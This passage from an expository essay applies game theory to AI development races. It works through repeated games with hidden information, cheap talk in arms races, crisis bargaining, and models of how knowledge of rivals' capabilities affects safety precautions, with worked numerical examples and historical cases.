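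The harder half of the proof shows that player 1 cannot get more than this. Player 2's belief stays between 0 and 1, and the best forecast of tomorrow's belief is always today's, so the belief cannot keep making large moves for ever. Once it has settled near some value q, player 1 must be behaving almost the same way in both states, and so gets little more than u(q). Averaging over the possible values of q gives at most cav u(p).

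The best plan can also be to reveal something but not everything. The report that Aumann (2025) reprinted as *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* has a section on each possibility. In Renault's example of partial disclosure, player 1 has two moves, top and bottom, and player 2 has three. In state a, player 1's payoffs against those three moves are 4, 0 and 2 for top and 4, 0 and −2 for bottom. In state b, they are 0, 4 and −2 for top and 0, 4 and 2 for bottom. When the states are equally likely (p = 1/2), full concealment and full disclosure both yield 0. Player 1 does better by picking one move at the start and keeping to it, choosing top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. Player 2's belief in state a then moves to 3/4 after top or 1/4 after bottom, and in both cases player 1 can guarantee itself 1 per round.

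Aumann summed up the theory for Hart by saying that, in the long run, "you cannot use information without revealing it". Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, point out that the informed player needs only a single disclosure at the start, rather than a gradual release. If it delayed the disclosure, its opponent could wait, and the rounds spent waiting would not affect the long-run average payoff. They extend this result to any payoff that no finite number of rounds can change. Their theorem does not cover payoffs that count early rounds more heavily than later ones.

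### What a developer's moves give away

A developer's chip purchases, releases and pauses can reveal its capability. Suppose a developer knows whether it is close to the next advance, and its rival puts the probability that it is close at 0.5. A developer that is close makes a large chip purchase in 80 per cent of quarters, and one that is far away does so in 40 per cent. One purchase raises the rival's estimate to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and a second in the next quarter raises it to 0.8. A first quarter without a purchase would instead lower it to 0.25.

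To reveal nothing, the developer would have to buy equally often whether it was close or far away. When far away, it would sometimes buy chips it had little use for, and when close, it would sometimes go without chips it needed. Similarly, if a developer pauses only when it has nothing important to train, its rival can infer this from the pause. To avoid revealing this, the developer must sometimes pause when it is ahead and give up part of its lead.

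Concealment is worthwhile if the rival could use the knowledge to copy the developer's method or rush out its own training run, as in the hidden lead example. If the rival has no harmful response, the developer can act on everything it knows, as in the hidden flaw example.

If the last round is known, the developer in the hidden-lead game can do better by tossing coins until then and using its secret only in that round, when the rival has no time to respond. Over four rounds this averages 5/16 instead of 1/4. The advantage shrinks as the game gets longer, because Renault's bound limits the informed side's average to 1/4 + 1/√T over T rounds. But AI developers may well expect a decisive round, such as a training run that would give its owner a lasting lead. If so, a strong developer that has acted like a weak one for years may still behave differently when that round comes.

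The argument so far assumes that both sides see every move. Aumann and Maschler also covered games in which player 2 only receives a signal of what player 1 did. The theorem still holds, but in calculating u(p), player 1 can now use any plan that produces the same signals in both states, even if the actions differ. A developer able to train in secret could therefore use its knowledge without revealing it. If monitoring made training runs visible, the developer would have to choose between using that knowledge and keeping it secret.

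The theorem also assumes a fixed state, whereas a developer's capability changes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) contrasts fixed and changing states. When the state is fixed, the informed player eventually stops revealing anything. A developer that keeps making progress keeps acquiring new secrets, so what its rivals learned last year may be out of date.

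### From one informed side to shared gains

Each side in gradual disarmament had private information, and the theory gives a weaker result for zero-sum games of that kind. Renault describes an example by Mertens and Zamir in which player 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of no more than −1/4 in every sufficiently long game, while player 2 cannot hold player 1's payoff below 0. Whichever side can adapt to the other's plan gains the difference, so no single value exists that both can secure.

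The zero-sum assumption is a more serious limit because it rules out shared gains, which are the reason for arms control. In the worked game, both developers prefer joint restraint to a race, and a conditional developer would want its rival to know its type. Hart raised this point with Aumann and added that the difficulty is passing the information on in a way the other side can trust.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proposed a solution called a joint plan. The informed player uses its first few moves as a code to announce something about its type, and the two players then follow a pattern of play agreed for that announcement. The plan must meet two conditions. Each type must do at least as well with the announcement it makes as with any other, and each side must get at least as much as it could secure if the other turned hostile, because hostility is the punishment for leaving the agreed pattern.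 Sorin proved in 1983 that such a plan always exists when there are two states, and Simon and colleagues extended the proof to any finite number in 1995.

So revealing information once, at the start, can still be part of an equilibrium. But these games no longer have a single value, since they usually have many equilibria with different payoffs. Hart showed in 1985 that some of these equilibria involve several rounds of disclosure. Between disclosures, the players may use a jointly controlled lottery. Suppose two developers must choose between two inspection schedules and each prefers a different one. Each picks heads or tails at random, and they reveal their picks at the same time. If the picks match, they adopt the first schedule, and if not, the second. As long as one of them picks fairly, the other cannot shift the odds from one half.

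A sharper result holds when each player knows its own payoffs. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, studies a case in which the uninformed player knows its own payoffs and both players discount the future. In a later paper, Pęski reports that, without discounting, the equilibrium payoffs match those the players could get by revealing everything immediately. They could then be completely open without losing any possible agreement. The disarmament problem does not meet the condition that players know their own payoffs, because the value of an agreement to one side depended on the other's arsenal. An AI developer also fails to meet it if the harm it would suffer from a rival's system depends on facts that only the rival knows.

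Repetition has a large benefit that the zero-sum theory leaves out. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2005), Aumann calls it an enforcement mechanism, because the threat of punishment in later rounds can deter cheating now if players care enough about the future. Suppose two racing developers play the worked game repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and both would train in every round after a violation. Holding gives each of them 4 in every round, while cheating gives 5 once and 1 in each later round. Both will hold if they value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The calculation fails if a single secret training run could end the contest.

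Uncertainty about types can help cooperation. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. The standard analysis predicts that the players will never cooperate if both players' payoffs are certain. A small doubt about payoffs is enough to sustain cooperation for most of a long game, although conflict breaks out in the last few rounds.

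### Did the agency use the research?

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns wrote their reports between 1966 and 1968. According to Hart, the reports were extremely hard to find for years, and enthusiasts passed around bootlegged copies. MIT Press published them in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

O'Neill judged in 1990 that the disarmament research had been too abstract to affect mainstream political analysis and too technical for political scientists who built models. Downs and Rocke took up the approach again only in the late 1980s, when they studied arms control with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. O'Neill's judgment concerns scholars, and officials could still have read the reports they had paid for. But Aumann, telling the story to Hart, mentions no American proposal at Geneva that drew on them. O'Neill also argues that game theory had little influence on nuclear strategy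 in general, citing a 1971 survey of 177 strategists outside government that found only two mathematicians.

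## Talks without enforcement: how fear spreads and what words can do

Rivals often have to negotiate before they can observe each other's moves, with no court to enforce what they agree. Baliga and Sjöström studied this situation in *Arms Races and Negotiations* and found that a small chance of meeting an aggressive rival can make an arms race certain, even when nearly every type of government would prefer that neither side armed. Cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect either side's payoffs, can then make a race unlikely.

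### A race that almost nobody wants

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each one's payoff is:

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −c | µ − c |
| It refrains | −d | 0 |

The cost of building, c, may be money or a leader's reluctance to arm. A government loses d if it is unarmed and its rival is armed, and gains µ if it is the only one armed. Each government knows its own c but not its rival's, so c is its type. The two costs are independent draws from one distribution, which both governments know. The highest possible cost is below d, so every type would build if it were sure that its rival would.

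A government whose c is below µ builds no matter what it expects its rival to do, like a racing type in the worked game. All the others are conditional types. In the worked game every conditional type needed the same level of trust to hold back, but here a government needs more trust the lower its c. These differences allow fear to spread.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely, d is 10 and µ is 0.4. Then 5 per cent of types always build. A government that puts probability p on its rival building will build too if

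c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

When p is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.88. Governments with costs between 0.4 and 0.88 therefore build because they fear the 5 per cent. That raises the share of types that build to 11 per cent, which frightens types with costs of up to 1.46, and so on:

| Step | Chance that the rival builds | Types that build have costs up to | Share of types that build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | any | 0.40 | 5% |
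| 1 | 5% | 0.88 | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.46 | 18% |
| 3 | 18% | 2.15 | 27% |
| 4 | 27% | 2.98 | 37% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.97 | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 5.17 | 65% |
| 7 | 65% | 6.60 | 82% |
| 8 | 82% | 8.00 | 100% |

Both governments can work through all of these steps in their reasoning before either acts. By the end, even a government with a cost of 7.9 builds. Its fear is justified, because its rival has reasoned the same way and builds too.

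Whether the chain runs to the end depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of types with a cost of c or less. The condition is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

Suppose a government with cost c expects only the types less reluctant than itself to build. If it stays unarmed, its expected loss is F(c) × d. When that loss is at least c, fear alone gives the government reason to build. If this is true of every type, no type can stop the chain, and an arms race is the only equilibrium for any µ above zero. The example meets this condition because F(c) × d is 1.25c. Cutting the share of types that always build from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent would add steps to the chain, but the arms race would still happen.

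The condition fails when few types have low costs. Suppose the same 5 per cent always build, but nearly all the other types have costs between 4 and 8. Hardly any type then has a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, so the chain stops almost at once and mutual restraint becomes possible. Kydd's 1997 model similarly has no contagion because its types are few and distinct. The condition also fails if both governments are almost certain of the rival's approximate cost. So the chain needs both a few aggressive types and wide uncertainty about how reluctant the rival is.

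Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add types with costs above d, which would refrain even against an armed rival. If costs in the example ranged up to 12 instead of 8, a sixth of types would be of this kind, and the chain would stop once another sixth were building. Openness on one side can also break the chain. If everyone in the original example learned that one government's cost was above 0.88, that government could refrain, since it would have only the 5 per cent to fear. Its rival could then refrain too, unless it was among the 5 per cent.

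### Why the toughest and the mildest send the same message

Each government can now say "dove" or "hawk" before it decides whether to refrain. Every type wants its rival to refrain, whatever it plans to do itself, so every type seems to have a reason to send the most reassuring message. Theorists call this the incentive to misrepresent. If all types send the same message, it reveals nothing about the sender's type. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under the multiplier condition, a race is still certain if types follow the natural scheme, in which those with costs below some threshold say "hawk" and those above it say "dove".

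Their solution divides the types into three groups. The "very tough" types have the lowest costs and include all those that always build. They say "dove", and so do the "normal" types, which have the highest costs. Only the "fairly tough" types in between say "hawk". What follows depends on who meets whom:

| | Rival is very tough (dove) | Rival is fairly tough (hawk) | Rival is normal (dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
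| Very tough (dove) | Both build | Both build | Only the very tough side builds |
| Fairly tough (hawk) | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
| Normal (dove) | Only the rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |

For the example above, their equations give 19 per cent very tough types, 17 per cent fairly tough and 64 per cent normal. If a government says "dove", there is a 64 per cent chance that its rival will refrain, against 17 per cent if it says "hawk". Very tough types care mainly about whether the rival refrains, so they pose as doves and then build. Normal types say "dove" because saying "hawk" would draw them into expensive races more often.

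A government that says "dove" and hears "dove" in reply still does not know what its rival will do. This uncertainty matters most to a fairly tough type, which wants to match its rival's action. If it says "hawk" instead, it learns from the reply what its rival will do. If the rival also says "hawk", neither will build, because a type that always builds would not say "hawk". If the rival says "dove", both will build. In return for this certainty, the fairly tough type accepts a smaller chance of restraint.

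This odd pattern makes talk useful because the fairly tough types would otherwise spread fear from the most aggressive types to the normal ones. By saying "hawk", they separate themselves from the types that say "dove". If both governments say "dove", each puts a probability of 19/83, or about 23 per cent, on its rival building. That is enough to frighten any type with a cost below about 2.6, but the normal types all have costs above about 2.9, so the fear does not spread to them.

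The very tough types send the same message as the doves. No other set of messages could reveal them all, because a type that always builds would not identify itself if that led its rival to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any cheap-talk equilibrium where an arms race is not certain, such types must sometimes arm while their rival does not. Normal types accept this risk as long as very tough types are rare enough.

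The main theorem states that the chance of restraint approaches certainty as µ, and with it the share of types that always build, shrinks towards zero. In the example it does so slowly (the figures are rounded):

| Types that always build | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Without talk, both governments would build in every case, so talk helps even in the first row. But this equilibrium no longer exists if more than about 7.6 per cent of types always build. Even when it exists, the governments may instead ignore everything said and build, or settle into another informative equilibrium in which both refrain only about half the time, however rare the aggressive types are.

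Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three strategies with two naval negotiations between Britain and Germany. In 1912 the British were sincere doves. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hawkish stance, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Britain was again conciliatory, and Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Hitler was an insincere dove: he signed the treaty without intending to respect it.

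These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The model implies that Germany in 1912, if it was a fairly tough type, would have refrained if Britain had sounded hawkish too. The paper offers no evidence for that. Its closest example of a successful hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later reached arms control agreements with it.

### When talk fails or does harm

Costless statements also matter in other models. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) studies crises in which a threatened state has options besides standing firm or backing down, such as building arms or changing its alliances. He finds that an adversary's statements can then change beliefs about its intentions.

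Talk is much less effective in Acharya and Ramsay's model, where both states are unsure whether military technology favours attack. In one of their three examples, no form of cheap talk produces cooperation. In the other two, talk fails if only one state can speak, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk also fails if both states can speak but each has only two possible messages, when the trust threshold is above 7/8 and each state prefers its rival to cooperate regardless of its own choice.

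Acharya and Ramsay attribute the difference to the source of the uncertainty. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments have private costs that make some care more than others about matching the rival, so different types choose different messages. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states are unsure about a shared fact and don't differ in this way. The paper leaves open whether a richer exchange of messages could help these states.

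Outsiders can use cheap talk to make conflict more likely. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who wants A's leader to be aggressive and knows how reluctant that leader is. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when it will move A's leader from restraint to aggression. Country B's leader therefore treats a provocation as a warning and becomes more aggressive, which gives A's leader a reason to do the same.

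Silence is not reassuring either, because the extremist also keeps quiet when A's leader is already aggressive. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist. But each expects the other to react to the provocation, and would do worse by ignoring it than by reacting too.

### What holds for any bargaining procedure

These results all depend on particular rules about who can say what, and when. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), asked what holds under any rules, including direct talks, mediation and arbitration. They build on a puzzle from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet states sometimes fail to find it.

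In their model, two states dispute a divisible good worth 1. If state 1 would win a war with probability p, and fighting costs the two states c₁ and c₂, then war is worth p − c₁ to state 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to state 2. Either state can reject a settlement and fight. To cover every possible bargaining procedure, Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle, a theorem that any equilibrium of any procedure has the same results as a simpler one in which each side reports its type and has no reason to lie. So if no truthful procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

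Suppose first that both states know p but not each other's costs of war. An arbitrator can propose a share of p for state 1 and 1 − p for state 2. Each state then gets at least what it would expect from a war, whatever its cost, so every type accepts. But in any procedure that always avoids war, all types of a state must expect equally good terms, because otherwise the types with worse terms would imitate those with better ones. Types that are more willing to fight can therefore get better terms than other types only in a procedure that carries some risk of war.

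Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose both states know the costs of war, but each is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only the state itself knows which it is. Equally matched states each have an even chance of winning, while a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.8. A strong state that does not know its rival's type therefore expects to win with probability 0.65.

If war costs each side 0.1, a strong state will not settle for less than 0.55 on average. A weak state can claim to be strong, so a procedure that always avoids war must also give it an average of 0.55. But the two sides have only 1 to divide and cannot both average 0.55, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If war costs each side 0.2, a strong state will settle for 0.45, so both sides will always accept an equal split.

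In general, peace cannot be guaranteed if the total cost of war is less than the sum of the chances of winning that each side's strongest type expects, minus 1. In the example, this threshold is 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, the total is 0.2, and an outside power could make up the difference with a subsidy of 0.1.

The two cases differ because a rival's aversion to war affects only what war is worth to the rival, while its strength affects what war is worth to both sides. AI developers' aims are more like aversion, and their capabilities more like strength. Suppose two developers are negotiating over how much computing power each may use during a slowdown. If each knows the other's chance of winning a race but not how much the other wants to avoid one, they can both accept shares in line with those chances. If either may have a hidden breakthrough, a developer that has one will want better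 terms, and a developer without one can make the same demand. This problem shrinks as a race becomes worse for both, for example because they might lose control of the system.

A developer may have private evidence that a training run is dangerous, and this part of its motives does not fit the division. The evidence also matters to its rival's payoff, so it resembles hidden strength more than a hidden cost.

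Fey and Ramsay also assume that the parties carry out any settlement they accept. This is why unknown costs can be harmless in their model but disastrous in Baliga and Sjöström's, where a government can promise restraint and then build weapons. A procedure that finds acceptable terms for a pause would not stop a developer from signing and then training in secret.

### Applying the results to a training pause

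The arms race model can be applied to a training pause if "building" means carrying out a frontier training run. The cost c then includes the expense of the run and how much the developer fears its dangers, d is the harm of holding off while a rival trains, and µ is the advantage of being the only one to train.

Some of the assumptions fit well, including the lack of enforcement and uncertainty about how reluctant a rival is. There is also some evidence that many people in the industry have conditional preferences. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But employees do not set their companies' strategies.

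The companies' leaders soon sent a similar message. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. In the model's terms, all four said "dove", as both the mildest and the toughest types would. Their statements rule out at most the types in the middle, and rule out no types at all if every company would have endorsed a slower pace whatever its plans. The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, said it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits. To tell sincere doves from insincere ones, rivals would need signals that are hard to fake.

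Talk can still help developers settle on restraint when restraint is one of several equilibria. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and risk a shared disaster if they get ahead of safety research. The firms have no private types. In the equilibria the paper compares, the firms always race when the risk is low and limit their pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and talk might help the firms choose restraint.

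Talk becomes much less useful if a secret lead is decisive. In the numerical example, if µ rose above 8, every type would train regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on communication do not apply when the first mover gains a large advantage. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal capabilities for some time, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

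Some models of AI competition assume that the advantage is large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma and defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing alone then always makes a side less secure, whatever the two have said to each other. Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when two states are almost level and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. Talking can help more in the part of their model they call "Trust", which is a stag hunt.

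Racing types also have to be rare. The cheap-talk equilibrium in the example fails once they exceed about 7.6 per cent of developers, and nobody knows their actual share. In the first version of the worked game, the share was 55 per cent. That version also has only two types, and both want the rival to hold, so both would promise to hold and the rival would learn nothing from the promise. The condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If each of five rivals independently has a 5 per cent chance of being a racing type, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is.

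Talk is also less promising if developers are mainly unsure about a shared fact, as in Acharya and Ramsay's model, rather than about each other's private costs.

Finally, a rival's training run may endanger a developer even if that developer is training too. In the arms race model, a government that builds loses nothing further when its rival also builds. Suppose instead that a developer loses an extra 0.4 whenever its rival trains, whatever it does itself. Its best action for any given belief about the rival stays the same, but every type has a stronger incentive to send the message that discourages the rival from training. More tough types therefore pose as doves. With 0.5 per cent of types always training, the chance that both developers hold after talking falls from 73 per cent to about 42 per cent. The danger of losing control of AI can therefore make developers' promises of restraint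 less informative, even though it gives them a stronger reason to want restraint.

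## Does knowing a rival's capabilities, or its evidence of danger, make a race safer?

Formal models give mixed results on whether openness about capabilities and evidence of danger makes a race safer. A developer that learns its rival is far behind can relax, while one that learns its rival is level with it has a new reason to hurry.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

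A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, η, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins safely, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to μ, so skill matters more when μ is larger. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes little difference, because it adds only 1 to a team's performance.

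With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose the same s and have an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth ηs more to it than losing. But the cut also costs it ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2η), or at full safety if μ is at least 2η.
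- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The more capable team wins, so a team with capability x expects to win with probability x/μ. The same balancing gives s = x/(1 + η), up to full safety. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams gamble, since they can win only if their rival is weak too.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** Only the leader's advantage, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − η)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/η, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is at least η. Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all.

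The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (η) | Capabilities unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it. But it would be hard to make a developer forget its own capabilities, so the practical choice is between private and public information, where the results are mixed. A disaster requires both teams to be weak when capabilities are private, but only requires them to be close in capability when that information is public. As skill becomes more important, the probability that both teams are weak falls much faster than the probability that they are close, so public information is more dangerous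 when μ is large.

### When the better team can lose

In this model, the slightest advantage in performance wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that assumption with a contest function, a formula that turns performance into a chance of winning. With kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ for the performance of state i, the formula is

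chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 60 per cent of the time when m is 2, 77 per cent when m is 6, and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. If so, a race to scale up known AI methods would be more decisive than a search for a new idea.

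Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. When capabilities are unknown, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(2η[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1, where F is the probability distribution of a state's capability plus the net effect of luck. The term in square brackets approaches 1 in a very decisive race and shrinks as luck matters more, so safety rises. When capabilities are private, the published solution is

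s(x) = [the integral of F(c)^η over all c up to x] / F(x)^η,

again up to a maximum of 1. Safety still rises with capability, and in a perfectly decisive race the formula reduces to x/(1 + η).

When capabilities are public, there is no general formula, but the case of two equal states is simple. If one state cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. This raises its expected payoff by ηs × mε/4, while the lower safety reduces it by ε/2. The two effects balance when each state's safety is s = 2/(mη), capped at full safety. With η at 0.9, equal rivals take every precaution until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.44 when m is 5 and to 0.22 when m is 10.

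Solving the model's equations for unequal states as well shows the two opposed effects of disclosure (η is again 0.9):

| Capability gap | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Laggard's safety, m = 5 | Disaster risk, m = 5 | Disaster risk, m = 10 | Disaster risk, perfectly decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

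States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, and the leader has room to be careful. But if they discover they are evenly matched, they cut their precautions, and the cut is sharper the more decisive the race is. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often each case occurs and how strongly the states react.

For μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is riskier when m is below 6 and public information is riskier when m is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, equal rivals who know they are equal soon see that a small advantage no longer gains them much, and they restore their precautions. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks for longer. When the race is perfectly decisive, the two settings are almost equally risky, at about 49 per cent each, as the middle row of the earlier table shows.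 With these values, public information therefore adds risk mainly in races that are highly but not perfectly decisive.

The model also allows the loser's precautions to matter, for example because a state that is behind runs dangerous tests. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and the risk rises. In a perfectly decisive race with unknown capabilities and the same μ and η, the risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

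At m = 5, a laggard takes fewer precautions the further behind it is. People may react similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other. Unsafe moves paid more immediately and brought faster progress, but they raised a participant's own risk of a setback if that participant won or tied. Participants who fell behind made more unsafe choices. Disclosing a wide gap could therefore make the leader safer and the laggard more reckless, and the net effect depends on how much damage a losing project can do.

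### Missiles, satellites and hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their results to four historical cases. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the US that it was too far behind to compete. He offered no proof, and the US, which believed it was losing, built faster. By 1961, when the US learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The US had more than 1,000 by 1965.

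The launch of Sputnik that same month was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the US satellite programme low priority, but he then made it urgent, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

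These cases show how the model's forces might work in practice, but they are weak evidence for it. Treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build weapons, so knowledge of the gap may not be what restrains them. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, since both superpowers were far ahead of it. In the missile race, the US was a leader that had been misled rather than a laggard that took risks, and in the model no state can bluff about its capability.

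States in the model also can't choose whether to disclose. If they could, a state with a commanding lead would want to prove it, and its rivals might then take silence as a sign of weakness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is better to reveal capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, and to keep them private in the final stages. But trust and inspection arrangements take time to build, and under this advice developers would have to dismantle them just as the stakes became highest. In a summary of the work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

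### A benchmark without private types

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, leave out private information and ask how the number of firms affects the risk of catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, more of the industry's resources go into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. The reason, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

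Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and that there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 50. With two equally strong firms, each expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. With five, each expects 12 − 20 = −8. A firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect −20, so all five stay in, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI. (In the actual model the chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of firms.)

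With private types, a firm would be unsure which of these situations it is in. If it thinks it equally likely that it has one serious rival or four, it expects an average of 1 from the race and would narrowly oppose a ban. Disclosing capabilities could reveal that there are four rivals, and every firm would then favour a ban, or that there is only one, and both firms would then oppose it more firmly. Disclosure can therefore create or destroy support for an agreement, even if it doesn't change how carefully anyone works.

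Private types would also complicate the finding that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to caution, because the rivals would have to judge whether the commitment was genuine. In a related model by Polborn (2025), the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. If recklessness were private, each firm would have to estimate how reckless its most reckless rival is, which is harder than estimating the average.

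The models differ on whether more competitors make a race safer. Polborn finds that additional players reduce recklessness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams increase the danger when capabilities are unknown or public, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. In the private case with μ = 6 and η = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

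### Sharing findings and seeing a rival stop

Telling a rival how capable one's models are is different from telling it how to build them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an extreme case of the latter, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead by working faster, and each bears all the hazard that its research adds, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. The result depends on every lab publishing immediately, because a lab that held back its best ideas for half a year would regain a lead.

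A developer may also want to know whether its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop permanently, but learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. In one example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately, but also one in which they race for ever.

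Faster news can undo this. When the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather keep going until it hears that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore be worse than none, even if a large one would help.

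### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A developer's type also includes its private evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two labs, each with its own system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a lab benefits when its rival slows down, the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

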